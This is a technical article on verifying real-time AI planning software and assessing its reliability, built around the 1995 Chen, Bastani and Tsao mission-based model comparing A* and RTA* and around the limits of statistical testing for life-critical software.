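# Verification and reliability of AI planning software under real-time constraints

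## What planning programs are and how deadlines make them fail

A planning program, or planner, takes a goal and a description of the current situation and produces actions meant to reach the goal. Planners route vehicles, run factory machinery and schedule spacecraft observations. Much of planning theory assumes that the program has unlimited time to find a plan. In a working machine, the plan must also arrive in time, so a planner can fail even when its code contains no error. Methods that look only for coding errors are unlikely to catch such failures. Research on how to check planners and assess their reliability draws on artificial intelligence, real-time computing and formal verification (the use of mathematical methods to show that a system meets its requirements).

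According to *Verification and validation meet planning and scheduling* (Orlandini, 2014), a planning system takes a model of its domain and a goal, and typically also has engines that execute and monitor the plan. The program that executes the plan, called the executive, starts and stops actions and reacts when one goes wrong.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot must reach an open lift at the far end of its floor before the door closes in 20 seconds. A direct corridor takes 12 seconds to drive, and a loop past the wards takes 18. The planner must pick a route and the executive must drive it before the door closes.

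### States, actions and search

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, in whatever detail the planner uses, such as where the robot stands, which doors are open and which parcels it carries. An action turns one state into another and takes time, measured here in seconds. The goal is any state in which the robot is inside the lift. *The Challenges of Real-Time AI* (Musliner, Hendler and colleagues, 1994) defines search as the process of finding actions that lead from an initial state to a goal state. Many of the problems of traditional AI fit that description.

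Search becomes slow because choices multiply. If the robot has three options at every junction, a route of 10 junctions allows 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, sequences of choices, and a route of 20 junctions allows about 3.5 billion. A computer that examines a million sequences a second needs about 0.06 seconds for the shorter route and almost an hour for the longer one. On a bare map, a program can avoid most of this work by recording the junctions it has visited, since a floor with 500 junctions has only 500 places to check. But if the robot is delivering parcels, the state also includes which ones have been delivered. Ten parcels multiply the 500 places by 1,024, and twenty raise the total above 500 million states. This growth is exponential, because each added parcel doubles the number of states the program may have to search.

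A heuristic is a rule of thumb that steers the search towards promising states. For the robot, it might estimate the seconds remaining by dividing the straight-line distance to the lift by the robot's top speed. A good heuristic can let the program skip nearly all of the states, but the number skipped varies from case to case. If a trolley blocks the direct corridor, for example, the straight-line estimate is misleading where the program relies on it most.

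### Average time and worst-case time

The running time of a planner therefore varies widely from one request to the next. Suppose the robot's planner answers 99 requests in 0.2 seconds each and takes 30 seconds over the hundredth. Its average is half a second, well within the 20-second limit set by the lift door, but it still misses one lift in a hundred. In *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995) objected that published analyses of planning algorithms covered only average time and memory, and so could not support a claim about reliability.

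Engineers of time-critical systems work instead with the worst-case execution time, the longest that a piece of code can take on given hardware. No method can find an upper bound for every possible program, because such a method would also determine whether any program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. Real-time programmers avoid this problem, as Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by giving every loop a fixed maximum number of repetitions and by banning or bounding recursion (a routine that calls itself). Even then, timing the code on many inputs generally gives too low a figure, because the slowest input may not be among those tried. Most of industry still relied on such measurements when Wilhelm and colleagues surveyed the field. Engineers can instead analyse the code together with a model of the processor to compute a bound that the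 true time can never exceed, though this overestimates the worst case somewhat.

Hardware can also affect a program's running time in unexpected ways. On one Motorola processor, a program could take longer to finish when its next instruction was already in the cache, the processor's small fast memory. The quick fetch gave the processor time to predict incorrectly what came next and load useless instructions, and undoing that took longer than a slow fetch would have.

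Planners are poorly suited to conventional real-time scheduling, which reserves the worst-case time for every task, because their worst-case time is often unknown or enormous. If the robot's scheduler reserved 30 seconds for a planning job that usually takes 0.2, the processor would use less than one per cent of the reservation on a normal request. Musliner and colleagues conclude that conventional worst-case scheduling of AI tasks gives a system that either cannot be scheduled at all or leaves its processor mostly idle. They also criticize the early practice of speeding up a planner until it met its deadlines in a set of test scenarios, since it could still be late in a situation outside the set. They use "real-time" to mean predictably fast enough, which raw speed alone does not guarantee.

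### Hard and soft deadlines

The consequences of a late response depend on the situation. A response that misses a hard deadline is useless or counts as a system failure, while one that misses a soft deadline only loses value. *Planning and Resource Allocation for Hard Real-time, Fault-Tolerant Plan Execution* (Atkins, Abdelzaher and colleagues, 2001) contrasts a mobile robot, which can slow down or stop to gain time, with an automated aircraft, which cannot.

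The same hospital robot may face both kinds of deadline. If it misses the lift door, it waits for the next lift and delivers the parcel a few minutes late. If the door starts to close while the robot is halfway through, a late answer means the robot is crushed. Many systems have a fallback action, a preset response for when no valid answer arrives in time. For a wheeled robot, the natural fallback is to stop. Stopping is safe in the corridor, but on the threshold it leaves the robot in the path of the closing door.

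### Three ways to plan under a limit

A* (pronounced "A star") is the standard method of optimal search. For each state n that it reaches, it computes f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g is the cost of reaching n and h is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. It always examines the state with the lowest f next. If junction A is 4 seconds from the robot with an estimated 7 to go, and junction B is 3 seconds away with an estimated 10 to go, their scores are 11 and 13. A* therefore explores beyond A, finds the direct corridor, which takes 12 seconds in all, and can then stop. If h never overestimates, any route through B takes at least 13 seconds, so the 12-second route is the fastest.

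The robot stands still until that proof is complete, which may take a long time. Korf (1987) argued in *Real-Time Heuristic Search* that existing heuristic searches did not suit real-time use because they could not commit to a move before finding an entire solution. His alternative, Real-Time A* (RTA*), interleaves search with movement. The program looks ahead a fixed number of steps, scores the states at that depth by g + h, makes one move towards the best of them and repeats. For the place it leaves, it records the second-best score, which estimates the time needed to reach the goal from there by another route. With the numbers above, the robot drives to A and records 13 for its starting point. If a trolley then blocks the corridor and every route onward from A looks longer than 17 seconds (4 to return plus the recorded 13), the robot turns round.

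RTA* takes a roughly constant time per move. In a second paper under the same title, published in 1988, Korf proved that it always reaches a goal eventually if the problem is finite, every move has a positive cost, the heuristic values are finite and the goal is reachable from every state. However, its route can be much longer than the shortest one. Korf tested the method on sliding-tile puzzles, in which the player shifts numbered tiles around a frame with one empty space. On the 15-tile version, looking 22 moves ahead and generating about 2,600 positions per move, RTA* took 106 moves on average, while the shortest solutions average 53. On the 24-tile version it took about 400, compared with an estimated optimum of about 100.

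The proof is also weaker than it may seem, because it sets no limit on how long "in the end" may be. The robot that drives to A and back has used 8 seconds, so the 18-second loop will now bring it to a closed door. A hard deadline also violates the last of Korf's conditions. Once the state includes the time, every state in which the door has shut is a dead end, from which no sequence of moves reaches this lift.

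Anytime algorithms instead find a usable answer quickly and improve it for as long as they run, so the executive can interrupt them and take the best plan so far. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, describes their use in domains where computing the optimal answer is infeasible or not worthwhile. A variant, the contract algorithm, receives its time limit in advance and only needs to have an answer ready by then. A plan that was usable when the program found it can become too late to use while the program tries to improve it. Suppose the robot's planner finds the loop after 0.1 seconds, finds the corridor after 3, and proves after 9 that nothing better exists. Stopping at 0.1 seconds gets the robot to the lift at 18.1, and stopping at 3 gets it there at 15. If the planner stops at 2.5, it still has only the loop, and the robot arrives too late, at 20.5.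 If it waits for the proof, the robot arrives at 21.

The important measure is total planning and execution time, so which kind of planner is better depends on the problem. *A Simple Testbed for On-line Planning*, by Benton, Do and Ruml, compares an optimal planner that takes 10 seconds to plan with a rough one that takes 0.1 seconds. If the optimal plan takes 2 seconds to carry out and the rough plan takes 4, the rough planner finishes first, with a total of 4.1 seconds against 12. If the plans take 100 and 200 seconds to carry out, the optimal planner finishes first, with a total of 110 seconds against 200.1.

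A planning program can try to calculate when to stop searching, but that calculation takes time too. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, studied an agent that may start to act before its search is over, which gains time but risks an irreversible mistake. They found the general problem intractable, though some special cases can be solved efficiently and simple approximate rules did well in their tests. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) describes a working planner that uses a decision rule of this sort. When time was tight, it outperformed a planner that had to complete its plan before acting.

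### The kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a coding error, or bug, such as reading the door time in minutes instead of seconds. Testing can expose the error, and a programmer can fix it permanently.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure from bugs. In a heuristic failure, the code runs as written but returns a poor plan because the search method takes shortcuts. For example, the robot goes round by the wards although the corridor is free. In a deadline violation, the plan, or the plan and its execution together, takes too long. Both stem from what Chen and colleagues call intrinsic faults, which are limits of the method that remain even after every bug is removed. A faster computer reduces deadline violations but not heuristic failures. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a program short of time may have to accept a poor plan that a full search would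 have improved. An investigator who sees only the bad route cannot tell whether the search method or the lack of time caused it.

A plan can also fail because of stale state, a description of the world that was true when planning began but no longer is. If an orderly pushes a trolley into the corridor while the planner is working, the resulting plan will suit the corridor as it was before the trolley arrived. Academic researchers long ignored this problem by assuming, as Benton and colleagues put it, that the world stops during planning. Sometimes the planner's own delay is enough to spoil the plan. In Benton and colleagues' factory example, a job arrives at time 5, each step takes 10 units, and another job has already booked time 30 to 40 on the machine the new job needs. The planner can get the new job through the machine before the booking if it answers within 5 units, but not if it takes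 longer.

Lastly, the planner and executive usually run as concurrent tasks, which can interfere with each other. For example, the executive might read "door open" from a shared record, the sensor task might change the record to "door closed" a millisecond later, and the executive might then send the command to drive. This is a race condition, an error that appears only when concurrent tasks run in a particular order. The error would not have occurred if the sensor task had run first, and a thousand test drives may never produce the harmful order. Faster hardware does not fix race conditions, and may expose a previously hidden one by changing the timing. In 1999, an error of this type halted NASA's Remote Agent, a spacecraft control program, in flight.

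### What can be checked, and how

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation means checking that the specification and the knowledge built into the system are right. If the lift door stays open for 20 seconds in the specification but the real door closes after 15, the robot can miss the lift even if engineers have completely verified its software.

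Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, sort the work by what is being checked. The planner's code is hard to test adequately because its search is complex and its range of inputs is huge, and engineers have mostly relied on generating hundreds of plans and checking each one. Mistakes in the model of the world are easy to miss because the resulting plans can be correct according to the model but useless in practice. A single plan is much easier to check than the program that produced it, since the checker only has to follow one course of action and compare it with the rules. A valid plan may still fail when the robot carries it out, because conditions arise that nobody modelled, so the running system also needs checks.

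The methods differ in what they can prove. Testing runs the system on chosen cases, so it can reveal errors but can't show that none remain. Model checking explores every reachable state of a finite model, so if it finds no violation of a property, the model contains none. The number of states can grow exponentially, as it does in planning, and Cesta and colleagues consider model checking practical only for models up to moderate size. The result also applies only to the model. If the model has a door staying open for 20 seconds, a 19-second plan will pass the check even if the real door closes sooner.

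A runtime monitor is a component, simpler than the planner, that watches the system as it runs and intervenes when a safety condition is about to be violated, so engineers don't have to foresee every case. On the robot, it might track the door's edge and drive the wheels clear of the threshold as soon as the door moves. It works without information about how the planner reached its decision, and it may be small enough for engineers to bound its worst-case execution time. It protects only against dangers its designers specified, and only if its sensors give enough warning for the wheels to respond.

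## A 1995 reliability model for a route planner with a two-minute deadline

If a planner can still fail after programmers remove every bug, engineers can't guarantee its success, but they can try to measure how often it fails. Software engineers had formulas for this by the 1980s. Most described a program under repair, in which each failure exposes a fault and each correction makes the next failure less likely. In *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs*, Bastani and Chen (1990) argued that these formulas needed changing for AI because some failures come from intrinsic faults rather than bugs, outputs are often hard to classify as simply correct or incorrect, and a program can produce a better answer by taking more time. They altered a standard formula to account for failures from intrinsic faults, and showed that a cost-based version of A* was less reliable than a node-based one under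 certain conditions.

Chen and Bastani (1991), in *Effect of artificial-intelligence planning-procedures on system reliability*, studied a single request to a machine that must compute and carry out a response within a time limit. They concluded that an optimal search might not always make the system more reliable than a non-optimal one. Bastani and Chen (1993), in *The reliability of embedded AI systems*, presented a general model for real-time planners and the hardware they control, with a simpler form for game-playing programs and stand-alone expert systems (programs that draw conclusions from stored knowledge). *A Software Reliability Model for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, also published in 1993, applied similar reasoning to a robot finding its path. The 1995 paper by Chen, Bastani and Tsao extended the analysis from a single request to a long series of requests and tested it on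 a simulated vehicle.

### Why the model counts missions

Chen and colleagues define reliability as the probability that, for each request from its environment, the system can plan and execute a response within the deadline. They call each request a mission. Their example is a combat aircraft that receives a target and must find a route to it, avoiding radar where it can, and fly the route before time runs out. They want to find R(N), the probability that the system gets through N missions without failing.

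The usual unit of software reliability at the time was hours of running. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, call execution time the basic dimension of reliability measurement, because software that never runs never fails. They add that the figures depend on processor speed. This makes execution time hard to use for a planner with deadlines, since a faster processor changes both the number of hours and the number of failures. A mission has a start, a deadline and an outcome, so failures can be counted per mission instead. If a planner fails once in 100 missions, a vehicle that drives 5 missions a day will fail about every 20 days, and one that drives 50 will fail about every 2 days. The planner is equally good in both vehicles, but only the failure rate per mission shows this. Chen and colleagues also assume that nothing fails while the vehicle is idle between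 missions.

Their earlier single-mission formula multiplied software reliability by hardware reliability and summed the products over every combination of planning time and execution time that fit within the deadline. To use it, an engineer had to know how both times were distributed, whereas the 1995 version requires only a list of failures from a test.

### Three kinds of failure

Each kind of software failure gets its own probability per mission: λ₁ for bugs, λ₂ for heuristic failures and λ₃ for deadline violations. If a bug spoils one mission in a thousand, λ₁ is 0.001 and a mission escapes bugs with probability 0.999. Two missions both escape with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and N missions with probability (1 − λ₁)^N. Chen and colleagues assume that the three kinds of failure occur independently of one another, so the probability of escaping all three is the product

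R(N) = (1 − λ₁)^N × (1 − λ₂)^N × (1 − λ₃)^N.

When λ is small, 1 − λ is almost equal to e^(−λ), where e is the constant 2.718. The product then shrinks to a single exponential:

R(N) ≈ e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)N).

Hypothetical failure rates illustrate how intrinsic faults limit reliability. Suppose bugs cause 1 mission in 10,000 to fail, poor routes 1 in 1,000 and lateness 1 in 2,000. These rates add up to 0.0016, so the probability of completing 100 missions without a failure is e^(−0.16), or 0.852. Fixing every bug would raise it to only 0.861.

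During testing the bug rate falls, because programmers repair what the tests expose. For this part Chen and colleagues borrow a formula by Musa and Okumoto, with missions in place of hours. After i test missions the rate is

λ₁(i) = λ₀ / (λ₀θi + 1),

where λ₀ is the rate at the start and θ (theta) measures how much each repair helps. With λ₀ = 0.1 and θ = 0.5, bugs spoil one mission in 10 at first, about one in 60 after 100 missions and one in 510 after 1,000. Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up early, leaving the rare ones for later. Musa and Ackerman recommend this formula where a program meets some situations far more often than others. Once the system enters service, repairs stop and λ₁ stays constant. The other two rates are constant throughout, since they belong to the planning method.

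### Estimating a rate from a list of failures

To estimate the rate of heuristic failures, a tester runs simulated missions and writes down the number of each mission in which one occurs. The estimate is the number of failures divided by the mission number of the last. In Chen and colleagues' example, failures at missions 2, 8 and 25 give λ₂ = 3/25 = 0.12, or about one failure in eight missions. Five missions then pass without a heuristic failure with probability 0.88^5, which is about 0.53. (The exponential form gives 0.55, as 0.12 is rather large for the approximation.)

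Dividing by 25 is right if the tester had decided to stop at the third failure. If the tester ran 100 missions and the last 75 passed, those 75 also count, and the failure rate should be 3/100. The probability that five missions all pass is then 0.97^5, or 0.86. The choice of divisor matters most when failures are rare. If only mission 2,000 in a test of 10,000 is late, the paper's rule gives a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, while dividing by all missions gives 1 in 10,000. If no mission fails, the paper's rule gives no estimate, because it divides by the number of missions up to the last failure.

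### Plans that are bad by degrees

The exponential formula treats every heuristic failure as a system failure. Chen and colleagues call this pessimistic, since a system can often tolerate an imperfect plan. They therefore grade each heuristic failure from 0 for a harmless plan to 1 for a definitely unacceptable one. Experts in the application area generally assign the grades during testing. The system fails when the running total of these grades exceeds a limit, X_L. The idea resembles the analysis of shocks in hardware reliability, where a part can survive one shock but fails after a long series.

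Two things are now uncertain: how many heuristic failures occur in N missions, and how bad they are. For rare independent events, the probability of exactly n failures is e^(−λ₂N)(λ₂N)^n / n!, the Poisson distribution. Write G⁽ⁿ⁾(X_L) for the probability that n random grades add up to less than the limit. The software then survives N missions with probability

R(N) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₃)N) × Σ e^(−λ₂N) (λ₂N)^n / n! × G⁽ⁿ⁾(X_L),

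where Σ means adding up the terms for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor in front covers bugs and lateness, which still end the system at once. Each term in the sum is the probability that n heuristic failures occur and together stay under the limit.

G depends on how the grades spread between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities in that range, to the grades from the test. In the simplest case every grade is equally likely. Then two grades add up to less than 1 half the time, three do so one time in six, and n do so with probability 1/n!. With that case, a limit of 1, and the rate of 0.12 from the example, the two rules compare as follows, leaving out bugs and lateness:

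| Missions | Survival if any heuristic failure is fatal | Survival if the grades must add up to more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

Grading helps a lot at first, but less over time. Each bad plan uses up part of an allowance, and the model includes no way to restore it, so a system that keeps failing will eventually exceed the limit, however mild the failures are.

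### The hardware term

A longer route wears the vehicle more, so the planner also influences hardware failures. The structure of a plan can affect them too. Suppose a robot reaches for an object by moving its hand, arm and leg at once, and any two of the three are enough. If each works with probability 0.99, the movement succeeds with probability 0.9997. If the plan is instead to move the leg and then the hand, both must work, and the probability of success is 0.98.

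For each test mission, Chen and colleagues calculate the probability that the computer survives the planning and the probability that the vehicle survives the drive, and multiply the two. If the product falls below a required level, they record a hardware failure. They estimate a failure rate per mission from these records, as they do for the software, and multiply R(N) by the resulting exponential.

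The experiment set a very strict required level of 0.99999. The vehicle breaks down at a rate of 0.00003 per minute, or roughly once in 20 days of continuous driving, so a 20-second drive carries a risk of 1 in 100,000. The model counts a slightly longer drive as a hardware failure, even though the chance of a breakdown is still tiny. The hardware-failure term therefore measures how often the planner exceeds a risk allowance, and it would badly overstate the number of real breakdowns if long drives were common.

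### The routing experiment

The test case was a simplified aircraft routing system, adapted for a ground vehicle. Each mission had a random map with 50 to 100 routing points, some joined by roads of 10 to 100 feet, and three radars placed at random between the start and the target. The vehicle had two minutes to plan and drive, because after that the target could have moved away. It drove at 10,000 feet a minute, and its computer examined about 2,000 nodes, or search steps, a minute.

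Each foot of road had a probability of detection, which was higher near a radar. The planner minimised a weighted mixture of distance and detection risk. If the chosen route had any risk of detection, the mission counted as a heuristic failure, graded by the total detection probability. The vehicle failed when these probabilities added up to more than 1.

A* plans the whole route before the vehicle moves. A route that visits each of 100 points once is at most 9,900 feet long and takes just under a minute to drive, so the two-minute deadline should always leave A* at least a minute to plan. It misses the deadline only when it needs more than about 2,000 nodes, which can happen because it keeps track of many partial routes at once.

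RTA*, which alternates between searching and moving, was included to avoid that delay. Korf had let it look many moves ahead, but Chen and colleagues limited its lookahead to the neighbouring points, and its estimate of the remaining cost ignores radar. RTA* therefore accounts for danger on the next road but not beyond it, even though the radars lie between the vehicle and its target. A* uses the same estimate, but it keeps comparing the true costs of whole routes until it finds the best one.

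Chen and colleagues simulated 10,000 missions with each algorithm, estimated the rates, and plotted R(N). RTA* was more reliable for up to about 2,600 missions, and A* beyond that.

The algorithm with more deadline violations is less reliable early on, because a violation can end the system on any mission, including the first. Radar exposure does little harm until the accumulated total nears a limit. In a hypothetical case, A* is late once in 10,000 missions and chooses almost perfectly safe routes, while RTA* is never late but uses an average of 1/3,000 of its exposure limit on each mission. After 1,000 missions, A* has survived with probability 0.90 and RTA* has used about a third of its limit. After 2,600, A*'s survival probability is 0.77 and RTA* is close to its limit. Around 3,000 missions, most of the vehicles that use RTA* exceed the limit, and their reliability curve drops steeply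 below the more gradual curve of A*.

Doubling the processor speed moved the crossing to about 2,500 missions. Chen and colleagues calculated this without new simulations, because both algorithms choose the same routes on the faster machine in half the time. Both became more reliable, but A* gained more because it had missed the deadline more often. The exposure that lowers RTA*'s reliability did not change, so A* overtook it slightly sooner.

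When A* becomes more reliable than RTA*, reliability is only about 0.8. Chen and colleagues consider that unacceptable for a real-time system, because one vehicle in five would already have failed. They conclude that the advantage of A* comes too late to be of much practical use and that RTA* remains a reasonable choice, especially for a vehicle built for a limited number of missions. Neither algorithm is good enough for a vehicle that must run indefinitely, because heuristic failures will eventually cause it to fail. In *Effect of parallel planning on system reliability of real-time expert systems*, Chen (1997) later argued that no one planning algorithm avoids every type of intrinsic fault on a single processor, and proposed running planning in parallel on several.

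The figure of 0.8 also helps show how much evidence supports the curves. If a system survives 2,600 missions with probability 0.8, then bugs, lateness and hardware failures together can end it no more often than about once in 11,700 missions, because e^(−2,600/11,700) is 0.8. A test of 10,000 missions is small for failures this rare, since it would contain about one on average. The early part of the A* curve, and therefore the position of the crossing, may depend on a single late mission, and one event is compatible with a true rate several times higher.

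### Does the crossing survive another failure limit?

Adding up detection probabilities is an odd way to decide when a vehicle has failed. Ten missions with a detection probability of 0.1 each add up to exactly 1, which is still within the vehicle's limit. The chance that radar has missed it on all ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If detection means destruction, the vehicle has probably been shot down by then, but the model still counts it as working.

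Chen and colleagues instead justify the sum on the grounds that each exposure puts the operators at some risk, and they will accept only a limited amount of it. The limit then works like a hospital worker's permitted radiation dose, where the worker has to stop when the total is reached, whether or not any harm has occurred. This rule is coherent, but it makes R(N) the probability that the vehicle has not been late, broken a hardware requirement or used up its allowance, rather than the probability that it is still intact.

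The main result depends on how failure is defined. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say, for example, that treating any heuristic failure graded above 0.5 as fatal and ignoring the rest may move the crossing. By their own formulas, this would remove it. Every kind of failure would then have a constant rate per mission, so each algorithm's reliability would be a plain exponential, e^(−aN) for A* and e^(−bN) for RTA*. These curves meet only at N = 0, so one algorithm would be better for every number of missions. The same happens if each detection destroys the vehicle with a fixed probability. The experiment has a crossing because exposure accumulates towards a limit, while lateness causes failures at a constant rate.

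An engineer choosing between the two algorithms therefore needs to define failure before looking at any curve. Bastani, Chen and Tsao (1994) compared several such rules for embedded computers in *Reliability of systems with fuzzy-failure criterion* and found that reliability depends significantly on the designer's choice of rule. The sum is clearly right for some systems. When a planner divides a route into segments and makes a small error in each, the errors add up and the vehicle ends in the wrong place. The case for the sum is much weaker for a vehicle under radar, and I would not expect a military user to accept it.

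### Failures that come in groups

The formula raises each probability to the power N, which is correct only if the outcomes of the missions are independent. In *Failure correlation in software reliability models*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000) call this assumption of independence perhaps the most stringent restriction in most software reliability models. Dai, Xie and Poh (2005), in *Modeling and analysis of correlated software failures of multiple types*, say the assumption usually does not hold.

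Missions in the 1995 simulation were independent, more or less by construction, because the program drew a new random map for each one. A real vehicle is more likely to cross the same valley every day for a month, and if the planner fails on the roads there one day, it will probably fail on them the next. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2009), in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, make a similar point about control systems, whose inputs change slowly, so an input that causes a failure is likely to be followed by similar ones.

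They looked for the effect in three real applications by counting pairs of consecutive runs. Suppose a program fails in 20 of 1,000 runs. If the failures are independent, there should be about 0.4 pairs of consecutive failures (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.02). If there are ten, the failures are clustering. In two of the three applications, the outcome of a run depended on one or more earlier runs.

The simplest model for such a program uses two probabilities: that a run fails after a success, written p₀₁, and that it fails after another failure, written p₁₁. Over a long period the share of failed runs is

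θ = p₀₁ / (p₀₁ + 1 − p₁₁).

This θ is unrelated to the θ in the formula for bugs. If a run fails 1 per cent of the time after a success and half the time after a failure, about 2 per cent of runs fail overall, and 1,000 runs contain about ten pairs of consecutive failures. After a success, the probability that the next 100 runs all succeed is 0.99^100, or 0.37. An analyst who knows only the overall failure rate and assumes that runs are independent would calculate 0.14.

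Assuming independence here makes the system look worse than it is, because the failures cluster and leave longer runs of successful missions between them. But a run of 1,000 missions without failure may mean either that the planner is good or that the test never reached the difficult valley. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2023) find that assuming independence sometimes still supports a cautious claim, though their earlier work showed that it can also make an assessment very optimistic. They give the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. Such a series is especially harmful when failures are graded, because it can use up most of the allowance in a few days.

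The three kinds of failure may also be linked. A map with many roads and badly placed radars can both delay A* and leave it with no safe route. Suppose 1 per cent of missions are hard in this way and produce both a late plan and a fatal route, while the rest produce neither. The true reliability per mission is 0.99, but the formula multiplies 0.99 by 0.99 and gives 0.98. Over 100 missions, the true survival probability is 0.37, and the formula gives 0.13. This error is conservative, but it is uneven if hard maps affect one of the two algorithms more than the other, and the model was meant to compare them.

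### A test that resembles use

The estimated rates come from test missions and apply to real ones only if both have the same operational profile, meaning the same situations in the same proportions. Musa and Ackerman make this a condition of any reliability measurement, along with a clear definition of failure, and recommend studying existing systems to learn how often each situation occurs. Chen and colleagues had no vehicle in service to study, so they generated maps at random and assumed that real missions would resemble them.

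A modest mismatch between the test maps and the maps in service can change which planner is more reliable. Suppose A* is late once in 1,000 missions on the largest maps and never on the others. If a tenth of the test maps are large, the test gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, and A* completes 2,600 missions without being late with probability 0.77. If half the maps in service are large, the rate is 1 in 2,000 and the probability falls to 0.27. A* would then be much less reliable than RTA* at the point where the published curves cross. Chen and colleagues say that the crossing depends on the mission profile.

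A random profile is also hard to justify for radar, because an opponent with three radars will put them where the good roads are and may move them on learning which routes the vehicles prefer. Random placement probably makes safe routes easier to find than they would be in use, but it is hard to say which algorithm benefits more. RTA* does worse if the radars are just beyond the next road, because it does not look that far, while A* may have to search longer for a way round.

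The simulation also keeps the radars fixed during a mission. The deadline allows for the target moving away, but nothing else on the map changes while the vehicle plans or drives. If a radar came on after A* had finished planning, the vehicle would follow an outdated plan into it. A tester would have to record this as a heuristic failure, even though the search had taken no shortcut and had found the best route on the map it was given. RTA* chooses one road at a time, so it could still turn away if its sensors detected the new radar. A test with changing maps might therefore favour RTA* for a reason that the 1995 comparison leaves out.

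## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Chen and colleagues drew their reliability curves from 10,000 simulated missions. Even if a planner completed all 10,000 without a failure, its true failure rate might still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

Let p be the probability of failure on any one test, and assume that the tests are independent of one another. All n tests then pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes, so the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

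(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. If the probability were higher, at least 95 out of 100 sets of n tests would include a failure.

If a planner completes 10,000 test missions without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the probability of completing 2,600 missions without a failure is e^(−0.78), or about 0.46. The published curves for A* and RTA* crossed at 2,600 missions, where they showed a reliability of about 0.8, but this test would only support a reliability of at least 0.46. Supporting 0.8 would take about 35,000 missions without a failure. If one test mission fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and 10,000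 missions then support a reliability of only 0.29.

### A target of one failure in a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of arithmetic to life-critical software and concluded that testing alone cannot show that it is reliable enough: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The most quoted target comes from civil aviation, where US guidance asks for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. The guidance excluded software faults from this figure, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable. The target is less extravagant than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft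 has many critical systems.

If each hour of running counts as one test, the 3/n rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. One computer would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 computers would need about 34 years. If the software fails during testing and a programmer fixes it, the count starts again, because the fix may have introduced a new fault.

Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of one failure in a billion 10-hour flights. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so a test of 10,000 copies would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. Because one failure is weak evidence, they also designed a test that could distinguish a system on target from one ten times worse. That test requires three failures, which would take about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

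Reliability growth models, such as the Musa and Okumoto formula that Chen and colleagues borrowed, can still require impractically long testing. With these models, an engineer measures how fast the failure rate falls during repairs and extrapolates, instead of testing the final program for centuries. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth, and according to a fitted curve, each repair divided it by about four. At that pace, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

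The data Littlewood and Strigini give from a command and control system show the same slowdown at much lower reliability. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total test time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364. The program became 3.6 times as reliable for nearly 12 times as much testing. Growth models also help only with bugs, not with a planner's intrinsic faults.

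### Adding what the assessor already believes

The 3/n rule uses only the test results. Engineers usually have other evidence, such as experience with similar programs, and Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as test results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini begin with an assessor who knows nothing and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After a failure-free period t₀, the assessor's belief in each rate is proportional to e^(−λt₀), the probability that a system with that rate would have survived the test. The chance of surviving a further period t is e^(−λt) at each rate. Averaged over the assessor's beliefs, it comes to

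R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If we count missions instead of hours, 10,000 failure-free missions give a probability of 10,000/12,600, or 0.79, of completing the next 2,600. This is consistent with the much lower figure of 0.46, which assumes the worst failure rate that the test allows at 95 per cent confidence, whereas 0.79 averages over all rates. The updated beliefs also give a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, the same bound as before.

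If a system has run through a test without failing, the formula gives it an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. An assessor with no prior evidence of the system's reliability must therefore observe a billion failure-free hours to claim an even chance of another billion.

An assessor who is more confident in a system beforehand needs less testing to accept it, but that confidence needs a basis other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure and that has passed a 1,000-hour test. To accept it, an assessor must have believed before the test that its chance of lasting a million hours was close to one half. In one of their examples, this prior probability is 0.458, so the test adds almost nothing to the assessor's confidence.

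A good record with earlier products could justify a strong prior, but only if the record were long. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Counting successes also requires knowing that each earlier product met its reliability target, which nobody can measure for very reliable software.

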